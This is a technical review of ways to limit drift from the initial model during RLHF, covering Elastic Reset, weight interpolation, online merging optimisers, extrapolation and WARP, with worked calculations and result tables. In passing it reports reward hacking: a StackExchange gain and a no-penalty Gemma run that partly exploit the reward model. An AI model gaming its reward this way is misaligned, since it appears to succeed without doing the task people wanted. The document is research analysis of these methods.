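The clearest result comes from the translation game, where Elastic Reset finished 5.5 BLEU points above the KL penalty in English and 0.3 below it in German. The English difference is too large to attribute to the choice of random seed, and the German one is small enough to ignore. Elastic Reset also beat multitask training, by 0.7 points in German and 1.1 in English. Multitask training needs the supervised data throughout, while Elastic Reset needs only a copy of the initial weights.

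These scores are not comparable with those of Lu and colleagues, although both groups used the same game. Even after drifting, the KL-penalised model scored 30.8 in English, higher than the 29.4 that Lu and colleagues' network scored before any drift. The two groups evidently started from networks of different quality.

In the GPT-2 experiment, the model completes film reviews from IMDB and earns reward for positive sentiment. Noukhovitch and colleagues describe it as a mock version of RLHF, with an automatic sentiment score in place of a reward model trained on human preferences. Elastic Reset did slightly better than PPO. Its sentiment score was 0.015 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, and its perplexity was 0.13 lower, a difference of about 0.004 per token in average −log p. A change of random seed could produce differences of this size, so the experiment is better evidence that Elastic Reset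 does no harm than that it helps.

The LLaMA-7B experiment is the closest to real use, because the model answers technical questions and the score comes from a learned reward model. Elastic Reset raised the reward by 0.96, compared with 0.81 for PPO. Unlike PPO, it also kept the HumanEval score at the initial model's level.

HumanEval contains only 164 programming problems, so the difference between 11.0% (about 18 problems) and 7.8% (about 13) is about five problems. If each model made one attempt at each problem, the standard errors of the two rates would be 2.4 and 2.1 percentage points, and the 3.2-point difference would be about equal to its own standard error. Testing both models on the same problems makes the comparison somewhat more precise than this, and averaging several attempts would remove some of the noise, but the result would still depend on a few problems that a weak model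 can barely solve. The effect is in the same direction as in the translation game, but this experiment provides little evidence about its size.

The table compares single points, but a KL penalty gives a frontier of trade-offs as β varies. A larger β in the translation game would have given better English but somewhat worse German. Every claim to beat the KL penalty depends on how fairly the paper tuned its KL baseline, which a later section discusses.

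### What each assignment contributes

A simple model shows why the algorithm has two assignments instead of one. Suppose training moves the weights one unit in a fixed direction between successive updates of the average. Let d = 0.99 and let the average update 100 times between resets. Without resets, the model would be 100, 200 and 300 units from θ0 at the times of the first three resets. The table gives its distance from θ0 immediately after each reset under three rules.

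| Rule | After first reset | After second | After third | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return to θ0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Return to the average, which then carries on | 37 | 74 | 112 | No limit |
| Elastic Reset | 37 | 61 | 76 | 102 |

Returning to θ0 keeps the model closest to its initial weights, but every interval starts over, so the run can never make more than 100 units of progress. Returning to the average preserves some progress each time. However, if the average then continues from its current value, the model keeps drifting away from θ0, at 37 units per interval instead of 100.

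Elastic Reset limits the model's distance from θ0. The average restarts from θ0 at each reset, so it still contains some of θ0 at the next one, and the further the model has moved, the more that portion pulls it back. The distance after a reset approaches 102 units. The model moves another 100 units before the next reset, so in the long run its distance from θ0 ranges between 102 and 202 units.

This explains why the model recovers quickly after a reset, the main advantage that Noukhovitch and colleagues claim for the average. A model that returns to θ0 has to relearn the whole task, whereas one that returns to the average has to relearn only part of it. Real training does not push at a constant speed, since the gradient of the reward usually shrinks as the reward rises, so the constant-speed model illustrates only how the two assignments work together.

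### How much of the initial model survives until a reset

The limit of 102 units depends on how many times the average updates between resets. After n updates, θ0 has weight dⁿ in the average, and the rest comes from the training run. The table shows this weight for the two decays that Noukhovitch and colleagues use, 0.99 and 0.995, and how much of the model's movement away from θ0 a first reset would keep, again assuming constant speed.

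| Updates of the average | Weight on θ0, d = 0.99 | Movement kept, d = 0.99 | Weight on θ0, d = 0.995 | Movement kept, d = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 10% | 90% | 5% |
| 100 | 37% | 37% | 61% | 22% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 80% | 8% | 63% |
| 20,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁸⁸ | 99.5% | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 99.0% |

The last row matters because the intervals between resets can exceed 20,000 training updates. If the average were updated after every training update, nothing of θ0 would remain in it at a reset. A reset would take the model back by about 99 of the 20,000 updates at d = 0.99, or 199 at d = 0.995. Setting the average back to θ0 would have no lasting effect either, since θ0 would disappear from it within the first thousand updates of the next interval.

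The two readings of the algorithm therefore describe different methods. If the average updates rarely, a reset is an interpolation towards the initial model. At 100 updates and d = 0.99, the averaged model lies 37% of the way along the path from θ0, and its KL divergence would be about 14% of the full value under the quadratic law. If the average updates at every training step, the reset keeps 99.5% of the movement and about 99% of the KL, so it would be wrong to describe Elastic Reset as anchoring to the initial model.

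At a decay of d = 0.99, the average still gives the initial model θ0 half of the total weight after 69 updates. To keep that share after 20,000 training updates, the average would have to update only about once every 290 training steps. The frequency of averaging therefore matters as much as the decay, and reproducing the method requires matching both, because the decay alone doesn't determine how often the average updates.

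The experimental results fit better with an average that retains much of θ0. Noukhovitch and colleagues describe a model that recovers after resets, but going back 99 updates out of 20,000 would leave almost nothing to recover from. Such a small reset would also be a surprising explanation for a 5.5-point advantage in English.

Another possible explanation is that averaging cancels some of the noise that each training update picks up from the particular answers in its batch. If the weights fluctuate independently around a steady path, an average with decay d cuts the variance of the fluctuations to (1 − d)/(1 + d) of its original value. At d = 0.99 that is 0.5%, so the typical fluctuation shrinks to 7% of its size. If a large part of the drift came from such fluctuations, copying the average into the model would remove it even if the average retained almost nothing of the initial weights.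 Averaging removes far less of the noise that accumulates from step to step, because the accumulated error is present in every set of weights that enters the average.

The reward immediately after a reset distinguishes these explanations. If the reset moves the model back towards θ0, the reward should drop noticeably, because the model loses part of what it learnt. If the reset removes noise, the reward should stay the same or even rise.

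### Resetting compared with stopping early

Training for less time also reduces drift, so a reset is worthwhile only if it does better than shorter training. Under simple assumptions, it does worse. Suppose that every 100 updates close 86.5% of the remaining gap between the reward and its limit of 1, and increase drift by 1. Two resets, after 100 and 200 updates, each halve both the reward and the drift.

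| Run | Reward | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| 300 updates, no resets | 0.998 | 3.00 |
| 300 updates, two resets | 0.927 | 1.75 |
| 175 updates, no resets | 0.970 | 1.75 |

The resets reduce reward by 7% and drift by 42%, but stopping after 175 updates gives the same drift with more reward and less computation. Early updates add the most reward per unit of drift. Halving the model's progress gives a reward of 0.43 at a drift of 0.5, whereas the original run had a reward of 0.63 at the same drift.

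A reset can help only if the averaged model is better than the earlier checkpoint with the same drift. Interpolating a finished model beats stopping early under the same condition, and there is some evidence that it holds: Ramé and colleagues' interpolated models did better than the training runs that produced them at the same drift. Averaging might improve the model by cancelling noise. Nikishin and colleagues' findings suggest that a partial return could also let an overfitted network learn better from the data it sees next. However, their agents overfitted because they trained many times on old data. PPO discards its data, so this kind of overfitting should be much weaker in RLHF.

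The final scores of the translation game are not enough to compare Elastic Reset with the KL penalty, because an earlier checkpoint of the KL-penalised run might have had better English and only slightly worse German. Curves of reward against drift over the whole of training are a better test.

### Choosing the moment to reset

Noukhovitch and colleagues picked the reset times by hand, which they acknowledge as a limitation. If the interval is too long, the model drifts far between resets, and if it is too short, the model spends the run recovering from them. The best interval depends on how fast the reward rises, so it probably differs between tasks. Tuning it requires several training runs, which makes the method less appealing for large models. Nikishin and colleagues had the same problem with their resets and suggested using feedback from the learning system to time them. They also proposed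 softening the sudden loss of performance by choosing actions for a while from an interpolation between the agents before and after the reset.

Noukhovitch and colleagues also list the lack of an independent reward model as a limitation, so part of the 0.96 gain on StackExchange may come from reward hacking. Scoring the outputs with a second reward model, trained on separate human judgements, would show how much of the lead over PPO is real. The translation game is less exposed to this problem because its German score compares the output with human translations.

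Soft resets avoid the choice of a moment by pulling the weights back a little all the time. Galashov, Titsias and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Stationary Learning of Neural Networks with Automatic Soft Parameter Reset*, treat the weights as following an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random motion with a constant tendency to return to a central value. In discrete steps, such a process has the form

θ ← γθ + (1 − γ)μ + noise

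where μ is the centre of the distribution from which the initial weights came. At γ = 1 and without noise, the weights stay as they are. At γ = 0 the step discards them and draws new ones, which is a full reset. The method adjusts the strength of the pull during training according to how much the data are changing, so it can reset strongly when old learning has become useless and hardly at all when it has not.

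If θ0 replaces μ and the noise is removed, each step becomes a small interpolation towards the initial model, with γ corresponding to η. In the constant-speed example, a pull with γ = 0.99 at each update would hold the model 99 units from θ0. This is close to the 102 units at which Elastic Reset restarts each interval in the long run, but the model would not move out to 202 units between resets, and there would be no sudden drop in reward to recover from.

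As with hard resets, a constant pull towards θ0 helps only if it removes drift with less loss of reward than a shorter run would. Galashov and colleagues tested their method on supervised learning with changing data and on off-policy reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from experience collected by other versions of its policy. They wanted to keep networks able to learn, and they drew the weights towards a random initialisation, which holds no knowledge to preserve. Their good results are weak evidence that the method would work on a language model, whose initial weights contain nearly everything it knows.

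## Interpolating a finished model back towards its initial weights

Unlike Elastic Reset, interpolating after training doesn't require a developer to choose reset times, but they still have to choose η. The evidence on which value to choose is mixed, since several groups got better models by moving back towards θ0 and one got them by moving further away.

### The precedent in image classification

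The method comes from work on image classifiers. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) started from models such as OpenAI's CLIP, which can sort images into categories without training on examples of those categories. These zero-shot models perform well even when the kind of image changes, for instance from photographs to drawings. Fine-tuning one on a single dataset raises its accuracy on that dataset but makes it somewhat less robust to such changes.

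WiSE-FT fine-tunes the zero-shot model in the ordinary way, then interpolates its weights back towards the original ones. The averaged classifiers were more accurate than the fine-tuned ones on shifted data and about as accurate on the original distribution. Accuracy remained high along the whole line between the two models. Equal weighting (η = 0.5) became a convention, so *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) adopted it as its default.

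The result for image classifiers may not carry over to language models trained with RLHF. An image classifier has the same task before and after fine-tuning, whereas RLHF raises a language model's preference reward but makes it worse at other tasks, such as translation. According to *Model Merging*, developers have still averaged fine-tuned models with their base models to restore instruction-following after training on bioacoustics or robotics, though researchers have studied this use less systematically than other kinds of merging.

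### Reward against retained ability in OpenLLaMA-3B

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested interpolation against many alternatives in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, an open reproduction of Meta's LLaMA with 3 billion weights, on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, to get θ0. They then trained it on preferences for helpful and harmless answers, mainly by rejection sampling fine-tuning. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, and they trained it on the answer to each prompt that the reward model scored highest.

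They measured retained ability with commonsense questions (ARC, RACE and PIQA), reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP) and French–English translation. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension scores fell throughout, while commonsense scores rose at first and then fell.

| Method | How it limits forgetting | Settings tried |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Uses a checkpoint from before the end | After rounds 2, 4, 6 and 8 |
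| Weight penalty | Penalises the size of θ − θ0, by absolute values or by squares | Five strengths of each |
| Low-rank adaptation | Confines the change in each weight matrix to a few directions | Ranks from 16 to 512 |
| Distillation | Penalises squared differences between the outputs of θ and θ0 | Three strengths |
| Moving average | Averages weights during training, after Noukhovitch and colleagues | |
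| Experience replay | Mixes pretraining text into training | Up to four times the preference data |
| KL penalty (with PPO only) | Subtracts β times the log-ratio from the reward | β = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 |
| Interpolation | Averages θ and θ0 after training | η from 0 to 1 |

Every method that reduced forgetting also reduced reward. Interpolation gave a better trade-off between the two than nearly all the other methods. This is some support for the assumption behind resets, that a model moved partway back towards its initial weights beats an earlier checkpoint with the same drift. Experience replay did better than interpolation on reading comprehension and worse on the other two kinds of task. Even four times as much replay data as preference data is only 1.6 billion tokens, about 0.13% of the 1.2 trillion in the pretraining corpus.

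The design of the experiment favoured interpolation, partly because of how Lin and colleagues trained the constrained models. They first ran rejection sampling without a constraint and collected its best answers, then fine-tuned θ0 on those answers with the constraint. The constrained models therefore learned to imitate an unconstrained model, and their training did not search for good answers closer to what θ0 would produce.

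The KL comparison is narrower still, with only three values of β under PPO. Lowering β should have extended the curve towards higher reward, but below 0.05 the model collapsed before it got there, consistently over more than 20 runs. Collapsing models suddenly refused to answer or stopped mid-sentence. In theory, an optimally trained policy interpolated at η matches a policy trained at β/η, so a wide gap between the two methods suggests that the penalised runs ended well short of their optimum. The experiment is good evidence that interpolation beats a KL penalty under an unstable PPO implementation, but weaker evidence that it does so under a well-tuned one.

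It is also unclear which η the paper recommends. Its formula puts the coefficient α on the fine-tuned model, so α should be η, and it advises α = 0.2 because this reduces the alignment tax without hurting reward. It would be very surprising if a fifth of the task vector kept all of the reward, since η = 0.25 kept only a third of the gain in the earlier two-token example. The advice makes sense if 0.2 is the weight on θ0, which means η = 0.8. I would check the code before using this number.

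### Different ratios for different layers

Lin and colleagues divided the 26 layers of OpenLLaMA-3B into an input part (layers 1–8), a middle part (9–17) and an output part (18–26), and interpolated one part at a time while leaving the other two fully fine-tuned. Interpolating the input part improved both the language tasks and the reward, at least over part of the range, whether the model had been trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO) or PPO. Fine-tuning had moved those layers in ways that helped neither measure.

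Heterogeneous Model Averaging uses this by giving each part its own ratio. It works as follows:

1. Fix the average of the ratios at a chosen value, which is meant to hold the amount of forgetting roughly constant.
2. Let the fine-tuned model answer the training prompts, and sample about 2,000 answers from the 5,000 with the highest reward.
3. Adjust the ratios by gradient descent so that the merged model gives those answers the highest possible probability.

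Step 3 replaces a reinforcement-learning problem with ordinary likelihood training of three numbers. As printed, the formula for the ratios makes them sum to the chosen value instead of averaging to it, presumably because a factor is missing. The method uses no data from the tasks it is meant to preserve, which Lin and colleagues regard as an advantage. They also tested the alternative, AdaMerging, which fits one ratio per layer to labelled examples. When fitted to reading comprehension examples, AdaMerging did little for commonsense questions.

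The separate ratios gave a better frontier than a single ratio under all three training algorithms. Three parts did slightly better than six or nine. The extra ratios seemed to overfit the reward, since adding more of them raised reward and lowered reading comprehension. One would expect this because the objective measures only closeness to the fine-tuned model's best answers, and holding the average ratio constant only roughly approximates holding forgetting constant. With enough ratios, the fit can move only the layers that hardly matter back towards their initial weights, leave the rest fully fine-tuned, and still satisfy the constraint.

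On larger models the gains were small. For the chat model Zephyr-7B-β, the method raised reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9 and translation from 36.6 to 37.2. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4, it raised the win rate from 8.1% to 9.3%, a difference of about ten of the 805 prompts.

Lin and colleagues explain the pattern by feature diversity. Their model of it is a linear classifier that relies on many weak features, each of which fails with probability p. Two models use n features each and share n<sub>o</sub> of them. If they solve similar tasks, averaging pools their features, and accuracy, which is an increasing function of (1 − p)√n for each model alone, becomes the same function of

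√2 (1 − p) n / √(n + n<sub>o</sub>)

The argument grows by 41% with no shared features, by 15% with half of them shared, and not at all with all of them shared. Averaging also gains nothing if the tasks have nothing in common. Early layers compute things that every language task needs, such as representations of words, so preference training and translation are similar tasks for these layers, and averaging helps both.

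The theory fits the layer results but doesn't apply neatly to this case. A fine-tuned model inherits nearly all its features from θ0, so n<sub>o</sub> should be close to n, where the predicted gain vanishes. A simpler explanation is that the updates to the early layers were partly noise or overshoot, which interpolating back towards θ0 removed. The experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

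### Merging at every optimiser step

A single interpolation can only trade between two models that already exist. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*, of Alibaba's Qwen team, wanted training to respond to the merge, so they moved it inside the optimiser. At first they merged the whole policy with the supervised model after each update. This was unstable and required keeping the pretrained weights in memory. The version they settled on adds a term to the update:

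θ ← θ + (1 − α)·F(Δθ) + α·F(θ0 − θ<sub>pre</sub>)

Δθ is the usual optimiser update, θ<sub>pre</sub> is the pretrained model from before supervised fine-tuning, and F sets randomly chosen entries to zero. This method is called OnDARE, after an existing merging method. A related method, OnTIES, keeps the largest entries and resolves sign conflicts between the two terms.

The online term pushes each weight further in the direction that supervised fine-tuning moved it, so despite its name, the method does not pull the model back to θ0. Suppose a weight was 0.15 after pretraining and 0.20 in the initial model, and preference training has taken it to 0.28. Interpolation would move it down towards 0.20, whereas the online term pushes it up, because supervised fine-tuning raised it, and keeps pushing by the same amount however far it has already gone. The method assumes that the abilities worth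 keeping lie in the direction of supervised fine-tuning.

The push that worked best was also tiny. Lu and colleagues got the best benchmark average with α = 5 × 10⁻⁷. They trained with DPO on 61,000 preference pairs, and if each step used 16 pairs, the pushes over one pass would total about 0.2% of the difference θ0 − θ<sub>pre</sub>. At their strongest setting, 10⁻⁴, the total would be 38%, and the model scored 1.00 on MT-Bench, the lowest possible score.

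They compared the optimiser with ordinary training on three models. Each cell gives the change in average score on 12 ability benchmarks, then the change in AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Method | Qwen1.5-1.8B | Qwen1.5-7B | LLaMA-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | +0.4 / +0.02 | +0.1 / +0.08 | +1.0 / −1.02 |
| One linear merge at the end | +0.2 / −0.96 | −0.2 / −1.65 | −1.2 / +0.02 |
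| OnDARE | +0.5 / +0.05 | +1.1 / +0.28 | +1.3 / +1.57 |

OnDARE is ahead in almost every cell, mostly by about a point. The single merge looks poor, but there was no alignment tax for it to reverse here, since ordinary training left the benchmark average level for the smallest model and raised it slightly for the other two. For LLaMA-3-8B, the merged model's average was 56.8, below both the initial model (57.7) and the fine-tuned one (58.0), so an interpolated model can be worse than both of the models it was made from.

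Lu and colleagues connected the two approaches by merging only every K steps. Setting K to 1 gives the online optimiser, and setting it to the length of training gives a single merge at the end. On the smallest model, with K between 5 and 200, the MT-Bench score fell steadily as K grew, and the benchmark average fell less. Frequent merging therefore seems to matter more for reward than for preventing forgetting, the reverse of what one would expect from a method for reducing the alignment tax. *ORBIT* (2026), which adapts language models to retrieval, drops the fixed schedule and merges according to the distance between the model in training and the original, which is one answer to the timing problem of Elastic Reset.

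With almost no KL penalty (β = 0.001), ordinary training of Qwen1.5-7B lowered its MT-Bench score from 6.97 to 6.25. OnTIES kept the score above 6.9, so it prevented the large drop but did not improve on the initial model.

### Extrapolating past the finished model

The coefficient η can also exceed 1, as in the ExPO method that Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*. They reasoned that if interpolated models usually fall between their parents in quality, a moderately trained model might lie between its initial model and a better one. Moving further along δ should then reach the better model without further training. They write the weights as θ + αδ, so η = 1 + α.

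They trained Zephyr-7B, which is built on Mistral's 7-billion-weight model, with DPO on 10%, 20% or all of the 61,000 preference pairs. They chose α with a reward model that was not used in training and tested the results on AlpacaEval 2.0. The win rates below are adjusted for length.

| Share of preference data | Win rate at η = 1 | Win rate after extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 8.7% | |
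| 10% | 10.4% | 16.3% |
| 20% | 12.9% | 21.3% |
| 100% | 17.3% | 20.2% |

With extrapolation, the model trained on a fifth of the data overtook the one trained on all of it. Raising the learning rate or the number of epochs on the same 20% gave a lower reward than extrapolation. Extrapolation also improved published DPO and RLHF models, by up to 6.8 points. The search for α needs no training, and a later version of the paper, retitled *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2024), reports that the search needs one graphics card with 24 GB of memory for a 7-billion-weight model.

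Part of the gain came from longer answers. For the model trained on 10% of the data, the win rate rose by 12.0 points, but by only 5.9 after adjusting for length. The preferred answers in the training set averaged 319 tokens and the rejected ones 277, so δ includes a shift towards longer answers, which extrapolation amplifies along with the rest of δ. Even at a small α, the model trained on 40% of the data wrote much longer answers without a matching rise in reward. The best α was smaller for models trained on more data.

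Zheng and colleagues say the method requires that the model has not reached its optimum and that δ points accurately towards better answers. They don't expect the second condition to hold for a pretrained model and the supervised model trained from it, or for two separately trained RLHF models.

Judged by preference scores, these models had not moved far enough from their initial weights, even the one trained on all the data. The KL theory predicts this, since raising η above 1 acts like weakening the penalty. A win rate cannot show whether an extrapolated model lies on a better frontier or only further out on the same one. Lin and colleagues measured the other axis, and a model can be undertrained for reward but already overtrained for translation.

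The Zephyr results are harder to reconcile because moves in both directions raised the AlpacaEval win rate. Lin and colleagues raised it by moving one Zephyr model back towards its initial weights, and Zheng and colleagues raised it by extrapolating another. The checkpoints differ, and the first gain is small enough to be chance. If both effects are real, the early layers may overshoot while the later layers fall short, so that the best η is below 1 near the input and above 1 near the output. Heterogeneous Model Averaging could test this if it allowed ratios above 1, but it restricts them to between 0 and 1.

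### Reasoning models: where the path is smooth and where it breaks

Since 2025, interest has moved to models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Interpolation could let users choose a balance between short answers that take little compute and long, accurate ones. Most of these experiments mix the weights of two published models with a common pretrained ancestor, one instruction-tuned and one trained for reasoning, so the other endpoint is not the reasoning model's own θ0.

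In *The Thinking Spectrum*, Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) mixed the weights of the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3 at two sizes. The two versions differ by 7.9% of the length of the weight vector at 4 billion weights and by 3.8% at 30 billion, compared with about 0.6% for pairs that others had merged successfully. Even so, no mixture broke down, and accuracy on competition mathematics and the number of tokens generally rose together. Some mixtures were more accurate than the Thinking model while using fewer tokens.

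The length of δ was therefore not a problem, but the direction mattered a great deal. Lan and colleagues also deleted a random half of the entries of δ and doubled the rest, which leaves the expected value of each entry unchanged. The resulting models almost entirely lost the ability to write. Each entry ends up either zero or twice its proper value, so the error is exactly as long as δ but has scrambled signs. A step of the same length along δ itself leads to a good reasoning model.

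They also found phase changes, ranges of η in which a slight adjustment altered behaviour sharply. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* describes the same Qwen3-4B path as smooth and monotonic, but its own figures contain the jump:

| η | Accuracy over five maths benchmarks | Tokens, relative to Thinking | Answers in thinking mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Instruct) | 78.4% | 37.5% | 0% |
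| 0.3 | 81.0% | 36% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 85.3% | 53% | 64% |
| 0.7 | 89.9% | 73% | 100% |
| 1 (Thinking) | 88.2% | 100% | 100% |

Accuracy climbs gradually with η, while the mode switches almost completely between η = 0.3 and 0.7. A linear change in the log-odds is enough to produce this switch. For example, if the Instruct model starts a chain of reasoning with probability 0.0001 and the Thinking model with probability 0.9999, linear interpolation of the log-odds gives a probability of 2.5% at η = 0.3, 50% at 0.5 and 97.5% at 0.7. Interpolation will produce a similarly abrupt change whenever fine-tuning reverses a near-certain choice.

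Near the switching point, the mode is also poorly matched to the question. At η = 0.5, the model reasoned at length on 83% of the primary-school problems in GSM8K but on only 50% of the problems from AIME 2024, a hard competition for secondary-school students. The paper addresses this by choosing η for each question, which raised overall accuracy to 91.6% with 71% of the Thinking model's tokens. A fixed η of 0.7 achieves most of this benefit.

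Interpolating between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B works less well. On GSM8K, the mixture at η = 0.5 was more accurate than the reasoning model (91.9% against 89.6%) and used a third of the tokens. On AIME 2024, it averaged 15,330 tokens per answer, ten times as many as the plain maths model, but was no more accurate. Both got 20% right, while the reasoning model got 43.3%. A developer who tuned η on easy problems would not have noticed this failure.

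*Don't Overthink It* (2025), a survey, reports that merging models shortened answers by up to 55% without loss of quality. *The CoT Encyclopedia* (2025) also found a mixture of gradual and abrupt changes when interpolating between a model trained on multiple-choice questions and one trained on free-form questions. Most features of the reasoning style changed gradually, but several crossed over near the midpoint on a general-knowledge test, and the transitions were most dramatic on mathematics problems.

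Models trained by reinforcement learning may be easier to interpolate because they move less from their initial weights. Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on five tasks, both by supervised fine-tuning and by GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm related to PPO. For mathematics, the length of δ was 6.5 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.78 after reinforcement learning. They then averaged pairs of models trained for different tasks, which halves each model's δ and adds half of the other's. The reinforcement-learned models lost 17% of their performance on average, and the supervised ones lost 22%. But on logic puzzles the reinforcement-learned model's score fell from 85.2 to 37.8. Adding the two δs instead of averaging them kept the score at 60.7, so the halving probably caused part of the drop, perhaps because a puzzle needs every step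 to be right.

Interpolation can also come before reinforcement learning. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies WiSE-FT to models fine-tuned on worked solutions. Late in that fine-tuning, a model solves more problems at the first attempt, but its attempts become more alike, so reinforcement learning has fewer distinct solutions to learn from. Averaging the late weights with the initial weights restored the variety and kept the first-attempt accuracy. GRPO then reached higher first-attempt accuracy with less data when it started from the averaged model than when it started from an early or a late checkpoint.

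## WARP: moving anchors, merged policies and repeated interpolation

WARP (Weight Averaged Rewarded Policies) averages weights at three points in RLHF. Ramé and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, built it to get more reward at a given KL from the initial model. One round works as follows:

1. Make M copies of the starting model and train each one by reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty towards a moving average of its own weights.
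2. Merge the M trained models by spherical interpolation, which keeps the merged model as far from the starting weights as the separate models were.
3. Interpolate the merged model back towards the starting weights.

The interpolated model at η = 0.3 becomes the starting model of the next round. After the last round, a developer can choose any η between 0 and 1 for the finished model.

WARP therefore still has a penalty on outputs and still runs a second model on every answer to compute it. Unlike in the standard KL penalty, this reference model moves away from θ0 during a run.

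### A penalty towards a moving average

The training algorithm is a variant of REINFORCE, which samples an answer and raises its probability in proportion to its reward. The KL penalty in that reward compares the policy with the model whose weights are the moving average θ̄, which starts at θ0 and has a decay of 0.99. In the first steps this is the ordinary KL penalty, but a run lasts 9,000 steps, and after 500 the initial weights contribute almost nothing to the average. For most of the run the penalty compares the policy with roughly what it was 100 steps earlier, so it limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it moves from θ0.

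The KL theory gives an estimate of how quickly the tie to the initial model loosens. The optimum for a penalty towards any anchor is the anchor's probabilities multiplied by exp(r/β). Suppose the policy reached this optimum at every step. Each update moves the anchor a fraction 1 − d of the way to the policy, and if the logits are linear in the weights, this multiplies the anchor's probabilities by exp((1 − d)r/β). After n updates the policy is

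π0 · exp([1 + n(1 − d)] r/β)

up to rescaling. This is the optimum for a fixed penalty towards the initial model with strength β/[1 + n(1 − d)]. At β = 0.1 and d = 0.99, the equivalent strengths are:

| Updates of the anchor | Equivalent fixed penalty |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.05 |
| 900 | 0.01 |
| 9,000 | 0.0011 |

A real policy learns too slowly to stay at the optimum, so it moves away from the initial model more slowly than this calculation predicts. But the calculation does explain why Ramé and colleagues found that halving 1 − d and doubling β had similar effects. The exponent grows by (1 − d)/β per step, so both changes should slow training by the same amount. In their experiments, each slowed training and slightly improved the frontier.

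The calculation also implies that a moving anchor follows the same frontier as a fixed one and only goes further along it. The Gemma 7B experiments fit this fairly well. Ramé and colleagues trained on conversation prompts, measured reward and KL every 100 steps, and stopped any run whose KL from the initial model reached 200. With no penalty, KL reached 200 in about 1,000 steps, and reward rose quickly, largely through reward hacking. With a fixed anchor, reward levelled off near −0.62 at β = 0.1 and near −0.46 at β = 0.01. (This reward model's scores are negative, so values nearer zero are better.) The moving anchor at β = 0.1 did better than both, but at low KL the fixed anchor with β = 0.01 matched it.

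A fixed penalty weaker than 0.01 might also have kept improving, and the paper discusses only the strengths 0, 0.01 and 0.1. The experiment shows that a moving anchor avoids the plateau without a search for the right β. It is weaker evidence that the moving anchor beats a fixed penalty whose strength has been chosen well. (The description of this experiment gives the update rate 1 − d as 0.1, but the appendix puts it at 0.01 for every run, so 0.1 is probably a misprint.)

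Ramé and colleagues also evaluated the moving averages as models in their own right. In runs with a fixed anchor, the averaged model matched or beat the model in training at the same KL. This is the condition under which a reset in Elastic Reset beats stopping early. Since this average keeps almost nothing of θ0, its advantage probably comes from cancelling noise.

### Merging separately trained policies

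The M runs start from the same weights and see the same prompts in different orders. For M = 2, their task vectors are δ<sub>1</sub> and δ<sub>2</sub>, and the angle Ω between them satisfies

cos Ω = δ<sub>1</sub>·δ<sub>2</sub> / (‖δ<sub>1</sub>‖ ‖δ<sub>2</sub>‖)

Plain averaging, or linear interpolation, gives the merged task vector

(1 − λ)δ<sub>1</sub> + λδ<sub>2</sub>

and spherical interpolation gives

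[sin((1 − λ)Ω)/sin Ω] δ<sub>1</sub> + [sin(λΩ)/sin Ω] δ<sub>2</sub>

where λ is the weight of the second model, here one half.

If both task vectors have length l, the linear merge has length

l √(1 − 2(1 − cos Ω)(λ − λ²))

and the spherical merge has length l whatever the angle. Suppose the two vectors are at 90° and have length 0.08, one lying along the first axis and the other along the second. Plain averaging gives (0.040, 0.040), with a length of 0.057, or 71% of the original. The merged model is closer to the starting weights than either of its parents, although nobody asked for interpolation towards the start. Spherical merging multiplies each vector by sin 45° = 0.71 and gives (0.057, 0.057), with a length of 0.08.

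At λ = 0.5, the spherical merge is the plain average divided by cos(Ω/2). This lengthens the average by 41% at 90°, by 15% at 60°, and not at all when the two vectors coincide. For two task vectors at right angles, spherical merging is therefore the same as plain averaging followed by extrapolation to η = 1.41. Ramé and colleagues tested how much this matters by letting η go up to 2 for both kinds of merge. The two frontiers were similar at low KL, and the spherical one was better at high KL. This difference may arise because they applied the formula separately to each of Gemma's 28 layers, so each layer had its own angle and lengthening.

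In these runs, the angles between task vectors were close to 90°, whereas earlier measurements on supervised fine-tuning had found 40° to 80°. Ramé and colleagues suspect that supervised runs resemble each other because they imitate the same answers, while each reinforcement-learning run trains on answers its own model generated. The angle between the full weight vectors was close to zero because the initial weights dominate both, so spherical interpolation of the full weights behaved like plain averaging.

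Merging two nearly perpendicular weight changes can reduce the KL without losing reward. Suppose that both runs gained the same reward G, and that the reward responds linearly to small changes in the weights. The plain average then also gains G, since it takes half the gain from each run. But the KL grows with the square of the change, so if the two runs altered the model's outputs in unrelated ways, the average has only half the KL of each run. The parts of the changes that raised the reward add up, while the parts that only caused drift do not. Spherical merging scales the average up until it has the KL of a single run, which raises the gain to 1.41G. With M runs the numbers are as follows.

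| Runs merged | Length after plain averaging | KL after plain averaging | Reward gain after spherical merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 50% | 1.41G |
| 3 | 58% | 33% | 1.73G |
| 5 | 45% | 20% | 2.24G |

These are upper limits because reward gains shrink as reward rises, and separate runs against the same reward model are unlikely to change the outputs in completely unrelated ways. If their changes overlap by a fraction ρ, the spherical merge has 1 + ρ times the KL of a single run.

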